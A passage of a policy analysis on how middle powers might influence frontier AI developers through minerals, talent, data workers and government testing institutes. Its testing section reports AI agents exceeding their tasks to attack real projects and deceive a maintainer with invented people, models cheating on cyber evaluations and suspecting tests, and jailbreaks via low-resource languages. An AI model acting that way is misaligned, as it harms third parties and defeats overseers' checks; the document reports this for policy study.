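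Cobalt fails this test because lithium iron phosphate batteries contain none. They made up more than 55% of the electric-car battery market in 2025, and data centres can use similar ones. Copper is harder to avoid, but reserves are spread over many countries, recycling supplies about a third of world use, and aluminium can replace it in some equipment. If Chile stopped exporting, other producers would gain much of its business, although new mines would be slow to help because they usually take a decade or more to go from discovery to first production.

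Most of Congo's cobalt goes to Chinese refineries, so an export ban aimed at a Californian developer would first hurt Chinese companies, many of which also own Congolese mines. Brazil could avoid this problem. It holds about a quarter of the world's reserves of both rare earths and graphite but produces almost none of either, so it could build refineries along with the mines. That would take years and would need buyers willing to pay more than the Chinese price.

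Export bans have brought mineral-producing countries money and factories. Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore in January 2020 so that companies would process it in the country. Investors, mostly Chinese, built a large smelting industry there. The EU complained to the World Trade Organization and won in 2022, but Indonesia appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which no longer had any judges, and kept the ban. Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the suspension with quotas that October, after the price had more than doubled.

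Both governments could enforce these bans at their own borders, and foreign companies that wanted the metal had a commercial reason to comply. Neither government demanded a change to a safety rule. A government that used such a ban to demand a stricter threshold for biological weapons would have to rely on Chinese smelting companies to put pressure on an American developer with whom they have no dealings.

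Helium is the most plausible of these materials to use as a threat, because chip factories have no good replacement for it in some steps. When neighbouring states blockaded Qatar in 2017, Qatar's helium plants closed for a few weeks, and chipmakers relied on stocks and other suppliers. A much longer halt would be more serious, but because helium is a by-product of natural gas, Qatar would have to give up gas income or waste the helium. It would also put at risk the largest American air base in the Middle East, which it hosts.

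Energy exporters have less direct influence over American data centres because the largest source of electricity in the United States is natural gas, which the country produces itself. Taiwan's chip factories are more exposed because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, including some gas from Qatar.

### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The United States has been organising many of these suppliers into a single group, Pax Silica. It launched the partnership in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to models. Seven countries signed at the start, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, and there were 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The EU joined in June, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced.

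In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members promise to reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers, protect sensitive technology and coordinate on investment security. The declaration calls trustworthy AI systems essential and includes frontier models among the areas for cooperation, but it does not mention risk thresholds or testing. It offers partners access to "the full stack of technological advancements" without stating the terms. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the declaration as a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies.

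A separate American text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (June 2026), bears more directly on the rules for AI developers and discourages stricter ones. Its signatories, which ITIF counts at 35, aim for a "pro-growth regulatory environment". The statement binds no one, and a government could still argue that safety rules support growth, but Washington could quote it against a member that wants to restrict models.

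Washington may also want members to avoid rival groups. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories says that the Pax Silica declaration is incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The most likely target is a Chinese-led AI organisation that Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica, but the wording is broad enough to cover an independent group of middle powers. Reuters, which reported the draft in August, could not establish whether the State Department would send it.

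In November ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The ten include Japan, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but not the Netherlands. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure together and to act against economic coercion. A member that withheld memory chips to change an American safety rule could expect others to call that coercion. The declaration also proposes five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation" policy and one on security and resilience. The security group could reasonably discuss how developers protect model weights from theft. That would be influence at level 2 (disclosure and procedure), and Washington might welcome it as a way to keep the technology from China.

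### Proposals to trade supply for a say

None of these disputes included a demand about a developer's risk thresholds. The governments were bargaining over exports, tariffs, investment and, in Japan's case, wartime compensation. Most analysts who recommend chokepoints to middle powers also have a different aim, which is to preserve those countries' access to the best models.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) makes a strong case for acquiring such leverage. It considers four futures, which differ in how fast AI advances and how far the best models lead cheaper ones. Holding a chokepoint would be valuable in almost all of them, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. If progress is fast and the lead is large, Washington will have more reason to restrict foreign access, and a country that supplies something essential will be harder to cut off.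 This supports building up chokepoints over many years, even if governments can't make much use of them now.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that if the United States denies middle powers frontier models, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. It also suggests that they demand that the United States pause or slow AI development if it seems to be heading for total dominance. Forethought concedes that selling to China is far outside mainstream opinion, and that the United States might refuse to pause because it would give up a great deal by doing so if the risk of losing control of AI is low.

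Threatening to sell to China might help a government get access, since Washington cares a great deal about staying ahead, but the threat is poorly suited to demanding caution. More chips would let more Chinese companies build dangerous models, and some of these companies have weak safety frameworks or none. American developers already cite competition to justify weakening their pledges to pause, and a stronger Chinese rival would make that argument more persuasive. A government that wanted stricter thresholds would do better to threaten to withhold equipment from both the United States and China, but it would then have to withstand retaliation from both.

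## Researchers and data workers

Frontier developers rely on other countries for people as well as equipment. Many of their researchers grew up abroad, and workers in Kenya, the Philippines, India and elsewhere label data and rate models' answers for them. Neither group has given its home state much bargaining power. A government can't order its researchers home from San Francisco, and developers can replace data workers in one country with workers in another, or with software.

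### Where leading researchers train and work

Much of the evidence covers researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a highly selective AI conference. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* treats them as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) compares a sample of these researchers from 2019 with one from 2022, using the country of each researcher's first degree as a rough guide to origin.

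| | First degree, 2019 authors | Workplace, 2019 authors | Workplace, 2022 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 59% | 42% |
| China | 29% | 11% | 28% |
| Europe | 17% | 10% | – |

Of the authors from 2019 who worked in the United States, 11% had earned their first degree in India and another 11% in Europe. Researchers who move to the United States tend to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 researchers from China who worked in the United States in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025. Developers publish less of their work than universities do, so the origins of their staff may differ from those of the published authors.

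Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. For every 100 who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in the year before last and 11 in the last year.

The United States tightened its visa policy in 2025. The government paused student visa interviews for several weeks that spring, and in September President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, which companies use to hire skilled foreigners. These changes can't explain the whole decline, which began years earlier, and the fee came too late to account for much of the drop in 2025. The fee is also small for a developer that pays a researcher millions, so it probably hurts universities and start-ups more.

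Some of these researchers may be choosing Europe. BCG (2026), a consultancy, finds that international moves by people with doctorates fell by 19% in a year, and that English-speaking countries lost ground to continental Europe. US-based applicants for the European Research Council's early-career grants rose from 60 in the 2024 call to 169 in the 2026 call, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Signal a Talent Exodus*, though these grants cover all sciences, not only AI. ThePrint reports that India's net outflow of AI talent in 2025 was the largest in Stanford's data and more than double Canada's.

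Lang, Zhukov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* that a small shift in where AI talent goes could matter a lot to the countries that gain from it. Stanford counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States and 48,520 in Germany, according to The Mainstream's *India ranks second in global AI talent pool*. If 1% of those in the United States moved to Germany, Germany's total would rise by about 4.5%.

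### What a home state can do

A state can't easily withhold people who want to leave. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, with narrow exceptions such as national security. A government that violated this right could stop only the researchers still at home, and those a developer depends on most already live near the developer's offices.

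Governments can instead pay researchers to come or return. The EU's "Choose Europe" programme offers €500 million for 2025 to 2027. If each researcher cost €1 million a year, including computing power, that would support about 167 people for three years. Governments can also fund training on condition that researchers return. Singapore's research agency, A*STAR, pays for students to take doctorates abroad if they agree to work in Singapore afterwards. Graduates who break the agreement have to repay the money, but a frontier developer could easily repay it for them.

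Schemes to recruit researchers can give a country experts for its universities and its government testing institute. They don't pressure a developer into adopting a stricter risk threshold, because the government would have to offer to stop recruiting in return, and it wants the recruits.

### The resignations of autumn 2026

Researchers can themselves pressure their employers by making a specific demand together. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned, and Sam Altman returned as chief executive within days.

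Acting alone, Jacob Coxon announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, because neither company was developing AI responsibly (Huamani, 2026). He gave up his shares two months before he would have owned them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. He also called on other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. The post had more than 150 million views within two days.

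Forlini (2026) criticised Coxon for not saying what people should do about the danger. A resignation can also achieve less without a specific demand, because the company has nothing to agree to.

By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, then published an essay urging safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies. A mass departure would slow a developer down, but if only the most cautious people left, less cautious colleagues would set the next thresholds.

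None of this gives the researchers' home states leverage. A government can bargain with a threat only if it can both carry it out and call it off. Bengio works in Montreal, but the Canadian government can't offer to withdraw his advice in return for a stricter threshold. Canada could still protect people who report dangerous practices, as the EU does. The EU's AI Office opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025, and a report from inside a developer would help it decide which documents to demand. This would be influence at level 2 (disclosure and procedure).

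### What data workers do and earn

Data workers do three main kinds of task. Labellers mark what is in an image or tag a passage of text as violent or hateful, and a model learns from these examples. Raters compare two answers from a chatbot and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then uses its predictions to train the chatbot. Content moderators decide which posts to remove, mostly for social networks such as Facebook. The same contractors often do all three kinds of work.

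Contractors usually hire the data workers, so a Kenyan who labels text for OpenAI may never deal with the company itself. Some of these workers are highly educated. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) profiles a Facebook moderator who had taught science at a university.

Pay for data work is low. A contractor in Nairobi paid moderators as little as $1.50 an hour to watch videos that included rape and murder, according to Nation. TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyans who labelled toxic text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid their employer, Sama, $12.50. The Washington Post found in 2023 that at least 10,000 people in the Philippines worked on Remotasks, a platform owned by the American company Scale AI, and that many earned less than the minimum wage. In India, which also has a large data-labelling industry,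 the non-profit Karya pays about $5 an hour, which suggests that low pay is partly the contractors' choice.

### The Kenyan court cases

Kenya is the main test case for whether data workers can hold a foreign technology company responsible for their treatment. Toussaint Nothias, a scholar at New York University, describes three cases against Meta that were still in progress in March 2026.

| Who sued | Complaint | Main rulings |
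|---|---|---|
| Daniel Motaung, a former moderator (May 2022) | Human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union busting | Kenyan courts can hear the claim against Meta (2023, confirmed on appeal in 2024) |
| Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute (December 2022) | Facebook amplified hate speech during the Tigray war | The High Court can hear the case (April 2025) |
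| 183 moderators (March 2023) | Unfair dismissal, and an instruction to the next contractor not to hire them | Meta was their "true employer", and interim orders covered pay and psychological care |

Meta and Sama deny wrongdoing, according to TIME. Meta argued in each case that it could not face trial in Kenya because it had no registered company there. In Motaung's case the judge disagreed, partly because Meta offers its products in Kenya and earns advertising revenue there. In the hate speech case the High Court relied on the centre in Nairobi where Sama reviewed Facebook posts (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). So employing data workers, even through a contractor, can bring a company before a country's courts in cases that are not about labour.

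A frontier developer that sells subscriptions in Kenya could also face the argument about revenue, but a Kenyan court would then apply Kenyan law, which has no provisions on risk thresholds.

The workers have won rulings but little money. Mediation with Meta failed in 2023, and that December the court refused to hold the company in contempt. In 2026 another 30 former moderators sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $27 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In November The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing companies (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*).

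### The government's response

Kenya's government wants the jobs and has mostly sided with the companies. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that Sama took its legal troubles to President William Ruto, and counts at least twelve publicly documented dealings between the state and large technology companies since 2023. In December 2024 Ruto told a public meeting that "we have changed the law, so nobody will take you to court again". He said Sama had planned to move to Uganda because of its troubles in Kenya, according to KICTANet's *Kenya's President Wades Into Meta Lawsuits*.

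Ruto was referring to a bill published a month earlier, which had not become law. The bill, reproduced in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), would make an outsourcing company responsible for its employees' claims and forbid it from arguing that someone else benefited from their work. It doesn't explicitly stop workers from suing the client. But it defines an employer as the person who signed the contract of service, so Meta could argue that only Sama was liable.

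The government's majority leader in the National Assembly presents the bill as a way to recognise remote workers and create jobs, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Workers who challenged it in court said technology companies had threatened to withdraw investment unless it passed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit. Some contractors may also dislike the bill, as a commercial lawyer quoted in TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* said its strict liability rules could deter outsourcing companies.

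A judge dismissed the workers' petition in June 2026 because the bill was not yet law. It had passed the Senate and was at its second reading in the National Assembly that July, according to *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* (Kipruto, 2026).

### How easily developers can replace data workers

Remotasks left Kenya in March 2024. It notified workers by email, and many lost their main income within days. The company gave no detailed public explanation, so it is unclear whether the disputes in Nairobi played a part. Meta's moderation work has moved as well. Sama closed its moderation hub in early 2023, more than 200 people lost their jobs, and Meta switched to another contractor, Majorel. By 2025 Majorel was moderating for Meta in Ghana, where workers were preparing their own lawsuits, The Guardian reported.

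Kenya depends on data work much more than the companies that buy it depend on Kenya. In April 2026, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 workers in Nairobi after Meta ended another contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that a few American companies provide much of the industry's large-scale work.

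The developer in the worked example makes $20 billion a year. Suppose it spends $20 million a year on 5,000 data workers in Kenya, who each work 2,000 hours at $2 an hour. If Kenya banned the work and the developer hired people in Uganda at $3 an hour, it would pay an extra $10 million a year. Even if the cheapest replacements cost $12.50 an hour, the extra cost would be $105 million, about a twentieth of what a stricter worldwide threshold would cost. The developer could also afford to triple Kenyan wages, but it has no commercial reason to offer more than $3 an hour while Ugandans will do the work for that.

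Developers also need less of this kind of labour than they used to. As models improve, an untrained rater can no longer tell which of two answers about chemistry or law is better, so companies hire specialists, often in rich countries. In September 2025 xAI laid off about 500 general data annotators and said it would hire many more specialists, according to Business Insider. Mercor, an American company that recruits such experts, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average, over forty times the Kenyan rate in the example.

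AI feedback replaces some human raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to a short list of written principles. A model, instead of people, then judged which of two answers was less harmful. People still judged which answers were more helpful. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically, without a human or AI rater.

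### Where data workers have more leverage

Language protects some jobs. A company needs people who read Amharic or Tigrinya to moderate posts from Ethiopia, and it can't easily find them in Manila. But it can hire speakers who live abroad, or respond to a shortage by moderating badly, which is what the Ethiopians accuse Meta of doing.

Workers can organise across borders so that a contractor that moves faces the same demands elsewhere. In April 2025, moderators from nine countries, including Kenya, Ghana and the Philippines, launched a global alliance of their unions in Nairobi. The African Content Moderators Union has also worked with a Swiss non-profit to trace the supply chain to clients such as Meta and OpenAI, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Workers can't sue a client they can't identify. To be effective, the alliance would still have to include most of the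 countries that compete for the work, and it has no way to stop developers from replacing human feedback with AI feedback.

Courts in a company's home country could remove much of the benefit of moving work elsewhere. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a claim by moderators over psychological harm, but the settlement covered only those who had worked in the United States. A 2017 French law makes large French companies answerable in French courts for failing to prevent serious abuses by their subsidiaries and regular contractors abroad. It applies to Teleperformance, which bought Majorel in 2023, but not to Meta or OpenAI. A similar American law would bind the developers, but Congress has not passed one.

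The Kenyan workers' clearest gain is the right to sue Meta in their own courts. The demands concern pay, psychological care and, in the Ethiopian case, how Facebook handles hate speech, but not thresholds for catastrophic risk.

Data workers could still make a demand more closely tied to a risk threshold. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got past the model's safeguards 79% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a developer needs fluent speakers to find out. A union of African raters could ask for tests in its members' languages before each release, which would be influence at level 2. If a model had crossed a threshold, failed tests would make it harder for the developer to argue that its safeguards were adequate.

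## Government testing institutes and their network

A government has something to offer AI developers if its experts can find flaws in a model before it is released. Britain has gone furthest in this. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many of the leading American models before release, although no law requires companies to share them. Developers have strengthened their safeguards in response to its findings.

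No developer is publicly known to have moved a risk threshold or postponed a release because of the institute's results. Its access to models is also fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them.

### What the UK institute can see

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the British government funded with £100 million in 2023. AISI says it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and it now calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

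The British institute's access to models depends on voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can't compel companies to share their models.

Developers have shared a lot with the institute on these terms. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, unreleased versions and internal security information, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The institute can also have developers switch off their misuse filters. This matters because a model that refuses to help make a virus might still be capable of it, and a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

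In April 2026 the institute tested whether early versions of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, would sabotage AI safety research. The tests simulated work inside an AI company, so they covered a model's use before release, which the EU's AI Act may not apply to.

A government with good testers can get access to models that other governments can't. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities, Britain's institute received it and published an evaluation within weeks. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the EU was offered access only after talks, and that most other governments had none. Britain's close security ties with the United States may also have helped, so the institute's skill is probably not the whole explanation.

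### The incident of July 2026

The institute's best-known finding came from a test that went wrong. Testers were comparing two simulated computer networks by having seven AI models attack them in 122 runs. In each run, an AI agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as retrieving a protected piece of data. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters.

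On 28 July security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs had taken a total of 19 actions outside their task, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

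Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The institute's own mistakes contributed, because in some runs its faulty instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent exceeded its task. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, and nobody had told any of them to deceive people.

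The incident alerted developers to a dangerous behaviour. It also gave them a reason to be more careful about sharing models, since the institute had no live monitoring that could have blocked the agent. Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations. The institute paused its own riskiest ones and resumed most testing by October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

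On 23 October the institute published an investigation of the incident alongside Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). By then Anthropic had run simulations in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time and its successor, Mythos 5.1, about 30%. By contrast, in the institute's simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

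### What developers changed

The table sorts the institute's possible effects on developers by how far each would reach into their decisions.

| Possible effect | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| A flaw fixed before release | Yes, in Anthropic's misuse filters |
| A safeguard strengthened | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| A threshold judged reached | No clear case |
| A threshold redefined | None |
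| A release delayed | None |

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that British and American government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests so that its filters missed them. The company redesigned the filters instead of blocking only that method. OpenAI said the same month that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count dozens of vulnerabilities found in pre-release tests, though finding a flaw doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it.

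Safeguards have improved over the same period. The institute's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method for getting around a model's safety rules. For the next generation of models they needed several hours, roughly 40 times as long, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The developers' own staff and other outside testers also contributed to this improvement, so the institute was responsible for only part of it. The institute could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested.

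These repairs usually help people outside Britain too, because a developer has little reason to leave a known flaw in the filters it uses elsewhere. The repairs change what happens after a model reaches a threshold but do not change the threshold itself.

If the institute has affected a larger decision, the most likely case is Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview. The institute found that the model was much better than its predecessors at multi-step attacks, but Anthropic had already restricted the model when this result was published. Anthropic said it did so because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. However, the institute had tested early versions of the model and may have given private advice.

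The institute has also not publicly asked for stricter thresholds. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to help write technical standards. Its lack of any effect on thresholds therefore doesn't show that developers would refuse such a request. But this restraint probably makes developers more willing to share models, and an institute that demanded delays might be given fewer models to test.

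### What the institute could bargain with

Developers accept testing partly because it saves them money. The developer in the worked example would lose about $770 million of its $20 billion yearly profit if a flaw discovered after launch forced it to withdraw its models for two weeks. If the institute's tests reduced the yearly chance of such a withdrawal by two percentage points, they would be worth about $15 million a year to the developer.

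The institute's testing is worth enough to the developer to justify some staff time and the risk of an embarrassing publication, but far too little to justify a stricter worldwide threshold, which would cost $2 billion a year. If the institute threatened to stop testing unless the developer moved its threshold, the developer would let it stop.

A published warning could harm the developer more, because customers, insurers or regulators might act on it. If the institute reported that a new model's safeguards had failed, the developer would find it harder to argue that the model's remaining risk was acceptable. This could give the institute some influence over whether a release goes ahead (level 5 on the five-level scale), but only if the result were clear and the institute were willing to publish it before the launch. A developer that feared such a warning could also stop sharing models with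 the institute.

### The interruption of September 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in early September without first giving the institute access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5 under a similar restriction, so the restriction alone doesn't explain the change.

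On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, explaining that "they're American companies". Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the institute would not get to test these models.

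The White House later withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Rozen, 2026). Pre-release testing has since resumed, and the institute had an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic launched it in November. The public reports don't explain why the White House withdrew the request, so it is unclear whether British pressure contributed.

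While the request was in force, the institute could still test models already on sale. Its results for GPT-6 Astra came out on 28 September. But Ticong points out that when a model is tested before release, the developer still has time to change its safeguards. After release, it has to repair a product that customers already use.

Britain had no legal means of responding to the American request. Parliament could require testing before a model is sold in the country, but this would influence only deployment terms (level 1), and a developer could respond by releasing its models later in Britain.

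### Evaluators with closer access

The American government has its own testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. Developers have a strong reason to cooperate with it, because their home government can restrict their exports. A presidential order of June 2026 asks them to let American agencies test new models for 30 days before release. If Britain has to test after those agencies, it may get only the last few days before a launch.

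The two governments also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, and in July 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at hacking. This cooperation gives Britain information, but it also makes its institute easier to replace, since a developer could rely on the American partner instead.

Private evaluators have recently begun working inside the companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

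People inside a company can see how it uses a model before release and how it makes decisions. A government tester who gets a finished version for a few weeks sees much less of this. The arrangement also lets developers credibly say that outsiders check their work, so they have less need of a foreign government for that purpose.

But developers choose these evaluators and agree the terms, and no government can instruct the evaluators to investigate something on the public's behalf. The UK institute also has colleagues in the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science agencies who know things about weapons and attackers that a private organisation may not. This expertise is probably its best argument for continued access. The two kinds of evaluator can also check each other's work. For example, the institute planned to have METR independently review the July incident.

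### The international network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only developing state among them. India and Brazil are not members.

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops the word "safety", as the American centre's did earlier that year, and describes a narrower purpose, which is to agree on how to test models and let each government decide what to do about the results.

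The members held three joint exercises in the network's first year.

| Exercise | What members tested | What they wanted to learn |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on two testing platforms | How differences in method affect results |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | How to build a shared multilingual test |
| July 2025 | Agents' handling of fraud, sensitive information and cybersecurity | Which problems of method arise when testing agents |

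Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* describes how members compared British and Singaporean software for running the tests. For the pilot, members also recorded details such as limits on the length of a model's answers, so that they could see why their results differed. In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of information, which covered nine languages, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The organisers were more interested in the methods than in how safe the models were.

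Kenya took part in the second and third exercises and contributed to tests in Swahili, where a developer's safeguards might be weaker than in English. The United States belongs to the network but is not on the published list of participants for either exercise.

Membership doesn't give Kenya the access that Britain has. Chatham House describes the network as "not designed for political action", and members have no joint procedure for demanding a response when one of them discovers a dangerous capability. Most members also have little power in their own countries. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their twenty jurisdictions lacks the power to act on its findings. The EU's AI Office is the main exception, because it can legally require access to a model.

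A developing state can still learn a lot without a developer's permission. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, and the UK institute gives away much of its testing software. Its guide to that software, published in June 2026, is meant to help other organisations with "building their own AISI". In the institute's tests, two recent Chinese open models were about as good at hacking as the frontier models of four to seven months earlier. A Kenyan team that tested those open models would learn roughly what the best American models could do half a year earlier. The team would need computing power and skilled staff, and would learn nothing about the safeguards American developers put around their own models.

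### How a test can move a threshold

Advocates of testing institutes can reasonably argue that the institutes have influence even if they never change a developer's threshold. A threshold may be a description of what a model can do, and someone has to decide how to measure that. Changing the method can make a model cross the threshold earlier or later, even if the wording stays the same.

The amount of computing power a tester allows can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. An agent can try more approaches to a task if the tester lets it run for longer. The institute has found that higher limits change how capable a model appears and how fast the frontier seems to move. Suppose a developer's threshold is the ability to complete half of a set of simulated attacks. A model that completes 40% with a low limit and 60% with a limit ten times higher would cross the threshold only in the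 second test.

The difference can amount to months. In February 2026 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At that rate, a method that doubled a model's measured capability would bring developers to a cyber threshold nearly five months sooner. Newer models have since improved faster than the estimate, which would shorten the difference.

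The number of runs also matters. Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that attacks real people during testing, and its new model does so in 1% of runs. A tester who made 43 runs, as the institute did with Mythos 5, would have a 65% chance of seeing no attack. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the tester would need 299 runs. The network could therefore make the promise stricter, without changing its wording, by agreeing on a minimum number of runs.

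Models are becoming harder to evaluate. The institute found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score may not reflect real hacking skill. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in the institute's pre-release tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that help people oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected. Developers have the same problem, so they have a practical reason to adopt better methods from an outside team.

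Developers don't have to adopt the institutes' testing methods. A developer could choose a cheaper test that its model passes, or raise its threshold to cancel out the effect of a stricter method.

Once the network had agreed on a good method, the EU could make it harder to ignore, because the AI Office could argue that a safety framework without it failed the Code of Practice's requirement to be "state-of-the-art". The AI Office has legal power over developers but few staff. If it worked with Britain, which has testers but no such power, the two could have some influence over where a threshold lies in practice (level 4). But the United States also belongs to the network and could oppose guidance that seemed likely to hold back American companies.

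## The American cut-off of June 2026 and other pressure on dependent states

Washington can cut off another state's access to American AI models, as well as oppose its ideas in a testing network. For eighteen days in June 2026, almost nobody outside the United States could use Anthropic's two newest models, because the Commerce Department had ordered the company to keep them from foreigners. A state that threatens to refuse a model must be able to do without it, and Washington can withdraw the model before the state acts on its threat.

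The United States has also used tariffs, visa bans and trade agreements against rules that its technology companies dislike, and some companies have withheld products from regulated markets. A government that demanded a stricter risk threshold could expect similar treatment, though none of these disputes was about risk thresholds.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

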